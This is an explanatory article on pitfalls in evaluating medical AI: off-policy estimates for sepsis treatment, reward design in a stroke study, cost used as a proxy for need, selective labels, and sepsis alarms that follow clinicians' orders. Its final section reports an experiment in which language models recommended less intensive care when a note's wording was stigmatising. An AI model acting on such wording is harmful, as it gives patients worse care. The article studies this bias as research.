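With weighted importance sampling, random doses scored better than the doctors and every learned policy except the deep Q-network. The deep Q-network narrowly lost to another crude policy, labelled "weight", which scored −3.78. The doubly robust results were even stranger, with every policy beating the doctors by a wide margin, including giving nobody any drugs. The deep Q-network ranked first, although its choices rarely matched those of doctors, and giving every patient the highest doses ranked second.

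The results depended on the reward. The learned policies generally beat the crude ones when Luo and colleagues rewarded only survival, but they won fewer comparisons than software that copied doctors when the reward was based on organ failure scores. However, conservative Q-learning beat the copying software on almost every measure among patients who recovered quickly but unsteadily.

The problem arises partly because analysts do not know the doctors' probabilities and have to estimate them with another model. The weights are calculated by dividing by these probabilities, so rare choices get large weights. If the true chance of a treatment is 2% and the model estimates it at 1%, the patient's weight doubles. Luo and colleagues found that the model made its largest errors on these rare choices. A standard technique for making its probabilities more realistic produced even more extreme weights,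 and some crude policies still scored higher than the doctors.

Random policies do not always score best. In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which also uses MIMIC-III sepsis patients, a random policy scored −8.27, well below the doctors and all the learned policies. But the evaluation of learned sepsis policies remains unsettled. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, compares three learning methods and finds that their estimated values vary substantially and have overlapping confidence intervals.

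### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Many researchers now report several estimates together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four to "triangulate" a policy's value. This is sensible because one method may fail when few patients match and another when its model fits badly, and these errors need not point in the same direction. It is less help with errors in the records themselves, which affect every method at once.

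In the original 1,000-patient example without the severity column, all the methods give the same estimate for "never treat":

- Importance sampling gives each of the 500 untreated patients a weight of 2, and 18% of them died.
- The direct method predicts the death rate of untreated patients, 18%.
- Fitted Q-evaluation does the same, because there is only one decision.
- The doubly robust method starts from 18% and finds that the average error among untreated patients is zero, so it makes no correction.

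The four methods agree perfectly, and the true figure is 30%.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) offers this kind of agreement as support for a learned policy.

| Method | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 |

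All three methods score the learned policy higher than the doctors, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. But their scores for the doctors differ by about nine points, even though the doctors' results are in the records. If all three use the same scale, at least one is wrong by far more than the advantage it is supposed to detect. The doubly robust estimate is also not independent of the others, since this method normally uses a fitted model of future reward.

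There are good reasons to expect a shared bias in sepsis records. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that doctors treating the patients in MIMIC-III probably used information that is not in the database. The records also lack labels for the moves to comfort care that Ren and Liao warn about. In studies they cite, the share of intensive care deaths that followed a decision to withdraw treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A method that cannot distinguish a move to comfort care from an ordinary dose reduction will misjudge the effect of reducing the dose.

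Researchers can introduce a shared bias when they compress each patient's history into a state. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove exactly when this does damage in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Merging patients with different histories is harmless if, for each treatment, they would all have had the same importance-sampling weight. Otherwise the merged records can fit more than one value for the policy, and no estimator can determine which is right, even with more patients. In the 1,000-patient example, untreated patients should have a weight of 1.25 if their illness is mild and 5 if it is severe. Merging the two groups leaves any death rate from about 11% to 45% possible for "never treat", even if the analyst knows how often doctors treat each group. The AI Clinician's 750 states could have merged patients in this way, although the database contained every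 measurement needed to tell them apart.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to report the effective sample size, along with the length of stay of the patients who receive most of the weight. A tiny effective sample size is a reason to distrust an importance-sampling estimate, though not necessarily one from fitted Q-evaluation, which does not use the weights. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the number of patients, and none of the sepsis examples above comes near that. An estimate can still be wrong when the effective sample size is large. In the example without severity, the effective sample size for "never treat" is 500 out of 1,000, but the estimate is wrong by 12 percentage points.

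Analysts often calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the same patients, which cannot show what happens to kinds of patients missing from the records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* also holds the fitted models fixed when calculating its intervals, so they leave out the variation that would come from retraining the models.

Luo and colleagues recommend comparing the learned policy with crude ones, which takes very little work and can expose a broken evaluation. In the 1,000-patient example, the apparent success of "never treat" would have alerted even an analyst who knew nothing about severity. The comparison can also raise a false alarm, because crude rules are occasionally right. "Treat everyone" is just as crude, and it really would have saved 30 more lives than the doctors did.

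Another option is to keep the new policy close to what doctors already do, which leaves more matching patients to test it on. A common way is to subtract a penalty for departing from the doctors' probabilities $\mu$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

The solution is to choose each treatment with a probability proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments and give the second to 20% of patients in some state, and the software estimates that the second treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points. With $\tau = 50$, the new policy gives the second treatment to 23% of these patients. The share rises to 40% with $\tau = 10$ and 65% with $\tau = 5$. A treatment that doctors never give has zero probability under the new policy, whatever its estimated value.

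Keeping a policy close to doctors' choices limits how much it can improve on them. If doctors are wrong about something, the policy will be mostly wrong about it too. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with doctors and how far its probabilities differ from theirs. These measures are useful for catching strange advice, but software that copied doctors perfectly would get perfect scores on both without improving treatment. Closeness also doesn't guarantee a usable test, since even following the doctors' most common choices left only 167 matching patients.

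*Conservative Q-learning* changes the estimated values themselves. During training, it adds a penalty to the usual error:

$$\lambda\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})\Big]$$

The first term is close to the highest value in the state, so the penalty grows when some other treatment looks much better than the one the doctor gave. It takes good results in many patients, not just two or three, to outweigh the penalty. A similar method, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only treatments that resemble those in the records for similar states. Both methods reduce the risk that software will choose a treatment because hardly anyone has tried it, as Gottesman and colleagues' software did, but they will also overlook good treatments that are rarely used.

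Neither method corrects for the unrecorded reasons behind doctors' decisions. In the example that leaves out severity, doctors treated half the patients, so neither choice is rare. The penalty narrows the gap between the two estimated values but doesn't reverse it, so the software still learns to treat nobody.

Software can also offer doctors a choice. Gottesman and colleagues suggest policies that give several treatments a reasonable probability, so that many more past patients keep some weight. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, present several options with a confidence level for each and flag those rare in the training data. They also found that confounding by indication had biased learned policies against aggressive treatment. Offering a choice lets doctors use bedside observations that the software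 lacks. It also makes the system harder to score, because the result depends on which option doctors pick, and old records don't show doctors choosing from such a list.

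## Does the recorded outcome show what the treatment achieved?

A policy's score also depends on which outcome researchers choose as the reward. A patient's recovery depends on both the treatment and how ill they were, and the illness often matters more. In the 1,000-patient example, treatment lowers the death rate by 5 or 10 percentage points, but severe disease raises it by 35 or 40. The outcome may also be a *proxy outcome*, a recorded quantity used in place of the health result that matters. For instance, American health systems have used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs.

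### A small gain in 44,894 stroke patients

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee of the South Korean medical AI company JLK, examines how the choice of reward can produce an apparent success. The patients had been admitted to 20 Korean hospitals since April 2018 with an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors chose among six drug strategies, which combined two kinds of blood thinner (antiplatelets and anticoagulants) with or without a statin, or used none of these drugs. The software made one decision in the acute phase and another at discharge, when it had little new information because 98% of the 421 features describing the patient had barely changed.

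The main outcome was the patient's grade on the modified Rankin Scale three months after the stroke, from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard reward was

$$-\frac{\text{grade}}{6} \;-\; 0.3 \text{ if the patient died} \;+\; 0.1 \text{ if the grade was 0 or 1}$$

plus a small reward for early changes in symptoms, which the registry lacked for about 80% of patients. A second version took off 0.2 points if the patient became markedly worse within 72 hours.

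Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's grade from 743 facts about them, and replaced the reward with $-(\text{grade} - \text{predicted grade})/6$. Reaching grade 3 now earned a positive reward if the model had predicted grade 4, and a negative one if it had predicted grade 2. The last three-month version also subtracted the predicted chance of early worsening from the penalty for early worsening.

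| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month grade, with death and recovery terms | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Three-month grade minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Three-month grade minus prediction, with the unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Three-month grade and penalty, both minus prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
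| One-year grade | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| One-year grade minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

One grade is worth 0.167 points, so even the largest gain equals about one patient in 12 improving by one grade. These estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation. In about 450 training runs, the values that the learning software assigned to its own policies (direct Q estimates) were 5 to 131 times as large, which is a good reason not to report them as evidence of benefit. That range doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, whose developers used importance sampling.

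An E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away, and its calculation requires a risk ratio. The gain of +0.0101 is a difference in average reward, so Rhee divided it by its standard error, which gave about 2.2, and used $e^{2.2}$, or roughly 9, as the risk ratio. The resulting E-value of 18.37 seems to mean that only an enormous confounder could explain the gain away, but it depends on how precise the estimate is as well as how large. Counting all 15 runs as independent, instead of only three, raises the E-value for the same gain from 18 to 302. Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard and warns that the high figure was misleading.

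### Why subtracting the prognosis should change nothing

Rhee concludes that because the reward was based on the raw outcome, it also reflected the patients' severity, so the policy got credit for differences in prognosis. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding" and considers it separate from the usual kind, in which severity affects who gets treated.

There is a serious objection to this explanation. A patient's condition before treatment is the same whichever policy the hospital then follows. If $g(L_0)$ is a prediction based only on that condition, and $Y^\pi$ is the outcome under policy $\pi$, then

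$$E[Y^\pi - g(L_0)] = E[Y^\pi] - E[g(L_0)]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting the prediction lowers the learned policy's value and the doctors' value by the same amount, and the difference between them should not change. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues prove this for a single choice between two treatments in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (2015). *Multi-Label Residual Weighted Learning for Individualized Combination Treatment Rule* (2023) points out that with several treatments, the subtraction also leaves their order unchanged. Discounting later rewards doesn't alter the argument here, because every stroke patient had exactly two decisions.

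If the estimated difference does change, something else must be wrong, and the 1,000-patient example can show what. Counting treated and untreated patients together, 9% of mild patients and 42% of severe ones died, so we subtract these as the predicted risks. The table gives the estimated effect of treating everyone instead of nobody, in deaths per 100 patients. The true effect is 7.5 fewer deaths.

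| Analysis | Using raw deaths | Using deaths minus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Severity in the state, exact estimates | 7.5 fewer | 7.5 fewer |
| Severity in the state, estimates pulled towards an average | 3.0 fewer | 7.0 fewer |
| Severity missing from the state | 15 more | 4.8 fewer |

The middle row imitates regularisation, in which machine learning models usually pull their estimates towards an average to avoid overreacting to chance patterns. Here, one model covers treated patients and another covers untreated ones, and each moves its estimates a fifth of the way towards its own group's death rate. The treated patients are sicker, so their group's death rate is higher, and moving the estimates towards it makes the treatment look less useful than it is. Subtracting the prognosis first removes most of the difference between the two groups' averages, and with it most of the error.

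*Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) named this problem "regularization-induced confounding". In *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017), Hahn, Murray and Carvalho show that it can cause extreme bias even when the data include every confounder and the model has the right form. The risk is greatest when the outcome depends strongly on prognosis and only weakly on treatment, and doctors decide whom to treat by how they expect patients to fare without treatment. Hahn and colleagues suspect that such decisions are common in medicine. Their remedy is to add each patient's estimated chance of being treated to the outcome model's inputs.

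In the bottom row, the prognosis model has data on how severe each patient's illness is, but the treatment software doesn't. The subtraction then corrects the direction of the result. It still understates the benefit, because the prognosis model was trained on patients whom doctors had often treated, so its predictions already include part of the treatment's effect. Rhee estimates that the stroke analysis could have lost up to 27% of a real effect this way.

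### What went wrong in the stroke data

Both problems probably affected the stroke study. The prognosis model used 743 facts and the state only 421, so the policy's evaluation lacked information that the subtraction could supply. For example, Rhee included the cause of the stroke, which doctors establish by the time of discharge, in the prognosis model but not in the state. The cause helps predict recovery and is related to whether doctors prescribe a statin, so omitting it from the state left ordinary confounding by a recorded fact.

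A simpler analysis of statins also suggests estimation error. Rhee fitted one model to the 40,571 patients who went home on a statin and another to the 4,403 who did not, then compared the two predictions for each patient. The models used 719 of the 743 facts, and the other 24 hardly varied in the smaller group. Subtracting the prognosis should therefore have made almost no difference, but it reduced the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Among the 9,900 patients whose chance of a statin was between 10% and 90%, it reduced the estimate by 90%.

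Even the raw estimate of the statins' effect is unstable. The figure of 0.0355 equals about 0.21 of a grade, but an appendix that breaks the effect down by age and sex gives an overall benefit of 0.006 of a grade for the same number of patients, apparently with the same method.

The direction of the error also fits poorly with the explanation that sicker patients got more treatment, which would normally make treatment look worse. Women aged 75 and over had the worst average outcomes and the lowest rate of statin use, 87.5%, compared with 92% for men under 65. If frail patients got statins less often, any difference in prognosis that affected the estimate would have made statins look more effective than they were.

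It is also unclear whether the prognosis model used only facts available at admission. Rhee describes its inputs that way, but the state was created by removing items from the same set, and those items include disability at discharge and length of stay. If the prognosis model used them, the subtraction may have removed a real benefit, since treatment in the acute phase can affect a patient's condition at discharge. The mathematical argument covers only facts that treatment cannot change.

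The three-month results are also hard to compare because the adjusted reward dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery. That change could explain part of the fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem because the raw reward already lacked those terms, and there the gain disappeared completely with the adjusted reward.

The policies may have changed along with the rewards. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% of patients under the standard reward to 2.5% after the three-month adjustment, which suggests the second policy stayed closer to doctors' choices and so had less room to outperform the doctors. A researcher would need to score the same policy with both rewards to isolate the effect of the subtraction.

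Rhee's practical warning still holds. Changes that should not have affected a sound estimate moved it by about as much as the claimed gain. For instance, subtracting the predicted probability of early worsening from the penalty, with the rest of the reward unchanged, moved the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025, although Rhee's test could not rule out chance. A hospital should not act on a gain this fragile. The claim of a new kind of confounding is much weaker, because missing facts and estimation error are enough to explain the pattern.

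The results also don't rule out a benefit from the policy, because the interval for the fully adjusted estimate extends to 0.0075, or about 0.05 of a grade. Any average benefit at three months was probably small, and there may have been little to gain in hospitals where doctors already gave anticoagulants to more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

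### A disability score for drugs that prevent strokes

Rhee acknowledges that the outcome, a Rankin grade of each patient's disability after three months, may also be a poor measure of what blood thinners do. These drugs mainly prevent another stroke, but disability at three months depends largely on the damage from the first one.

A separate analysis of 32,583 patients therefore examined new strokes directly, adjusting for recorded differences. Neither statins, nor two antiplatelet drugs together, nor anticoagulants in patients with atrial fibrillation were associated with significantly fewer new ischaemic strokes. But patients who received two antiplatelet drugs had a slightly lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.94).

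Choosing a more relevant outcome did not remove the confounding. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, the rate of strokes of any kind was about one percentage point higher in those on anticoagulants. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs cause strokes, because the patients who received them were sicker at admission and the comparison group had only 527 people.

### Cost in place of need

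A proxy can fail even when the software predicts it accurately. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial system that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

The system used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors reviewed others who scored above the 55th percentile.

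Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with a median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

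The gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Low spending could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or that they had gone without care, and software trained on costs cannot distinguish the two.

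Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the percentage of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same information, changing only the outcome the models predicted, called the *label* in machine learning. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

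| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predict every outcome reasonably well, but the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubles when the label changes from cost to illness. An analyst who compared only the models' accuracy might miss this difference.

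Doctors' reviews corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, and 29.2% if it had chosen the same number of patients by predicted illness.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same data and training process but replaced cost with an index of predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

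Changing the label brought the prediction closer to need, but need is not the same as benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients whom the programme would help most is a causal question. Health systems avoid it by assuming that the sickest patients will benefit most. But a patient with two neglected conditions could gain more from a nurse's help than one with many conditions who already has excellent care. Diagnoses also depend on access to a doctor, so a count of chronic conditions can miss some of the same unmet need that costs miss.

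The proxy was still in use after 2019. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress on the problem in a KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist wants hospitals to audit products for bias before buying them and to require openness from vendors in the contract.

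### Choosing and varying the outcome

The outcome should be one that the treatment can plausibly change and that patients care about. Researchers should also consider how software could improve the measured outcome without helping anyone. Zhao notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and that a reward for taking medicine as prescribed ignores whether the medicine works. Death is harder to dispute as a measure of outcome, but it is rare in many conditions and may come long after the decision.

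Combining several outcomes gives the software more to learn from, but someone has to decide how much weight each gets. In the standard stroke reward, death and grade 5, the most severe disability, differ by 0.47 points. An improvement from grade 2 to grade 1 adds 0.27, partly because of the bonus for good recovery. Two such improvements therefore outweigh the difference between one patient dying and surviving at grade 5. Some patients and doctors might accept that trade, but few would notice it in the formula. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

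Some treatments should be ruled out rather than given a large penalty. If a dangerous reaction subtracts 100 points and happens to 1% of patients, it lowers the average score by only one point. Software that maximizes the average score will still choose the treatment if its benefit is worth two points. Zhao therefore advises against relying on penalties alone to exclude treatments on clinical grounds.

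Zhao also argues that the main analysis should test other reasonable rewards. If a small change in the reward's weights leads to very different treatment, there is a problem with the objective, and the study has no best policy to report. In Luo and colleagues' sepsis experiments, for example, the ranking of policies depended on the reward.

Researchers need to separate changes to the reward that reflect different values from changes that are only technical. Giving more weight to death than to disability can properly lead to a different policy. Subtracting a prognosis based on pre-treatment facts should not change the policy, so a large shift after that subtraction is a sign of missing information or poor estimation. Each test should change only one part of the reward and score the same policy before and after the change.

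A study should report deaths, disability and serious side effects separately, whatever reward the software learns from, because a combined score can rise while one of them gets worse. It should also compare these results between groups of patients who received the same score from the software. In the care-management study, comparing predicted with actual costs had revealed almost nothing wrong, and the researchers found the bias only when they looked at patients' health.

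## What happens when clinicians' judgments serve as the correct answer?

A diagnosis has some of the same weaknesses as cost, because it enters the record only if somebody suspects the disease and looks for it. Developers train many medical AI systems to reproduce what clinicians diagnosed, ordered or wrote, and then score the systems by how well they do so. Software trained this way can learn clinicians' mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them.

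### Patients nobody tested

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with symptoms that could come from a blocked heart artery. Of the 200 who look ill, 60 have a blockage, as do 40 of the 800 who look well. Doctors test only the people who look ill, so the hospital records 60 blockages and misses 40. In this problem, called *selective labels*, the records contain the outcome only for patients whom clinicians chose to test.

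An analyst can make two opposite mistakes here. The first is to count untested patients as healthy. The software then learns that people who look well have no risk, although their true risk is 5%, and a test on the same records gives it a perfect score. A better model that flagged the 40 missed patients would appear to raise 40 false alarms.

The other mistake is to train the software only on tested patients and then use it on everyone. If the database doesn't include how ill people looked, the software learns a risk of 30% and predicts 240 blockages among the 800 untested people, six times the real number.

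With $X$ for the recorded facts, $T=1$ for patients who had the test and $Y=1$ for a blockage, the risk is

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid X,T=1)\,P(T=1 \mid X) + P(Y=1 \mid X,T=0)\,P(T=0 \mid X)$$

The records supply everything except $P(Y=1 \mid X,T=0)$, the risk among untested patients. The first analyst sets it to zero and the second assumes it equals the risk among tested patients. Without any assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%.

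### Who should have had a heart test

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital to learn about the untested patients. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheter examination of the heart arteries after 2.9% of visits. About 15% of the tested patients then had a stent or bypass surgery to restore blood flow, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict positive results from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, and checked it on patients left out of the training data.

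Over-testing was easier to show, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The average test cost $89,714 per year of life gained, below a common limit of $150,000, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit.

Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they might have had good reasons not to test the rest. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results. The tested patients in the same data had only 266, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered the prediction implausible. When they added electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which doctors had seen but the model had not, the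 predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one. The doctors had used real knowledge in choosing whom to test, so their disagreement with the model did not prove them wrong.

The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage over the next 30 days, and compared the rate with the 2% risk at which widely used guidelines suggest considering a test. Among untested patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6% had such an event. That group was only 0.15% of untested patients, but the four highest-risk groups, together 6.9% of the untested, all had rates high enough to justify considering a test.

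High-risk patients who did not have an electrocardiogram had an event rate of 4.3%, still about twice the guideline level. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail to treat would normally still have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Its absence suggests that doctors had not recognised the danger in these patients.

The last piece of evidence came from differences between shifts. Patients seen by some triage teams were more likely to be tested, and which team a patient saw depended on when they arrived, so the shift could serve as an instrumental variable. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift had no clear effect on survival. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the death rate within a year was about a third lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a difference of roughly 2.6 percentage points.

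Testing alone can hardly explain such a large difference. On a Monday evening, for example, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of high-risk patients and the lowest-testing ones 16.8%. For testing alone to explain the difference, nearly every additional test would have had to prevent a death. In another of the researchers' estimates, the top quarter of shifts tested 32.3% of high-risk patients, which makes the result less extreme. Staff on those shifts may also have been more careful in other ways, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that this should have helped lower-risk patients too. The evidence that doctors missed some high-risk patients is good, but the scale of under-testing is very uncertain. The researchers' estimates of it range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number of patients already tested.

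They also compared doctors' decisions with the test results. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who had a blockage used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Software trained to copy their testing decisions would learn this cruder rule and would score better the more closely it followed it.

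### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

In 2021 the same two researchers and three colleagues tried changing the label. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same arthritis grade on X-rays. Stress or other causes outside the knee could explain this, or the grading scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss some of the damage.

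Researchers trained a neural network, without using the radiologist's grade, to predict each patient's own pain score from 25,049 knee X-rays, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a standard scale. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

| Gap in pain by | Explained by radiologist's grade | Explained by network |
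|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

So X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade leaves out. Learning these signs would not have helped software match radiologists' grades, however many X-rays it was trained on. The choice of patients also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse group explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, but one trained on the same number of X-rays, none from Black patients, explained only 2.3 times as much.

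Pain is also an imperfect label. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen comment on a study using A.I* points to psychological and social causes of pain, including stress from racism. The network had only the X-ray, but it could have used features that are associated with being Black or poor and don't cause pain. It also predicted pain within racial groups, so it did more than recognise race. Its predictions were weak, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features it used.

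Using the network's score instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement, from 11% to 22%. Finding out whether surgery would help those patients requires estimating the effect of treatment, not only measuring pain better.

### Sepsis alarms that follow the doctor

The timing of a judgment can matter as much as its accuracy. A hypothetical hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without, and an alarm that goes off whenever a doctor orders a blood culture. Doctors order cultures for 90 patients in each group. The alarm catches 90% of the sepsis cases and stays silent for 90% of the other patients, which gives an AUC of 0.90. If only the alarm's output before the doctor's order counts, the AUC is 0.50, because the alarm never goes off until a doctor already suspects an infection.

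A real alarm can depend on orders in a less obvious way. In addition to the AUC figures given earlier, Kamran and colleagues measured how the first Epic Sepsis Model's alerts performed at the threshold their hospital used.

| Predictions counted | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% |
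| Also before the first sepsis-related order | 20% | 5% |

The AUC was 0.61 for predictions made before doctors ordered fluids but 0.53 for predictions made before they ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect an infection.

To separate copying doctors from the effect of having less data early in a stay, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic facts about the patient and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the strictest rule, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Part of the drop for Epic's model therefore seems to come from having less data, and the rest is consistent with the model having relied on doctors' actions.

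The evaluation may have exaggerated the drop because it judged each hospital stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, by Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, points out that a longer stay tends to have a higher maximum by chance alone. Cutting off predictions early for sepsis patients, but continuing them until discharge for many others, could lower the AUC and perhaps help explain a figure below 0.5. It is safer to conclude that the alarm gave little early warning than that it was worse than guessing. Epic's second version performed much better in the 2026 tests described earlier.

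The usual definition of sepsis already depends on cultures and antibiotics. Do and colleagues had no culture records for patients in Berlin, so they inferred an infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Taken literally, this rule also excludes a patient with sepsis who died on the second day, and the evaluation would penalize an alarm that caught such a patient.

Even when a label is correct, its timing may be wrong for an alarm. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard research definition. Software that perfectly predicted when patients meet that definition could therefore recommend treatment too late. But all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey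 doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the clinicians would have treated.

### Judgmental words in the notes

Language models can read the free text of a record, where clinicians describe patients in their own words. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 66,297 sections of notes from clinics at the University of California, Irvine. Software drafted each section from a recorded conversation, and a clinician then edited it. Using a list of 251 terms, they found stigmatising language in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added such terms to 5,453 sections and removed them from 3,307.

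Many of these matches may be harmless, because "control" accounts for 35% of those in the drafts and doctors routinely use it about blood pressure or blood sugar. The pattern is more convincing for plainly judgmental words such as "refused", which clinicians added 109 times and removed 12 times. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that once a term is in a record, staff can copy it into later notes.

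Treatment decisions can carry a similar bias. *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a review led by the University of St Andrews, which found a persistent difference in the treatment offered to women and men with comparable conditions. Software trained to predict doctors' choices could learn to recommend less active treatment for women, and would score higher for doing so if it were judged by its agreement with those doctors. Less active treatment is sometimes the right choice, so establishing which group got the better care requires data on outcomes.

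Both findings concern what clinicians write and do, and don't show how an AI system responds to it. Testing that response requires an experiment that changes the wording of a record while keeping the patient the same.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They wrote descriptions of invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced neutral phrases with ones expressing doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version was "insisting" on that pain score in the other. They kept vital signs and test results the same and had the models choose among four treatment plans.

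All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care after the stigmatising version of the note. A single stigmatising sentence could be enough to cause this, and more sentences had a larger effect. Giving the models more room to reason helped somewhat, while having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

Some of the paired phrases differ in more than tone. In one pair, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently" overuses it, and a careful doctor might respond to that difference. The patients are also invented and have no outcomes, so we can't assume that less intensive care was worse care. But the effect went in the same direction in every model, and Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors reacted to such notes in much the same way.

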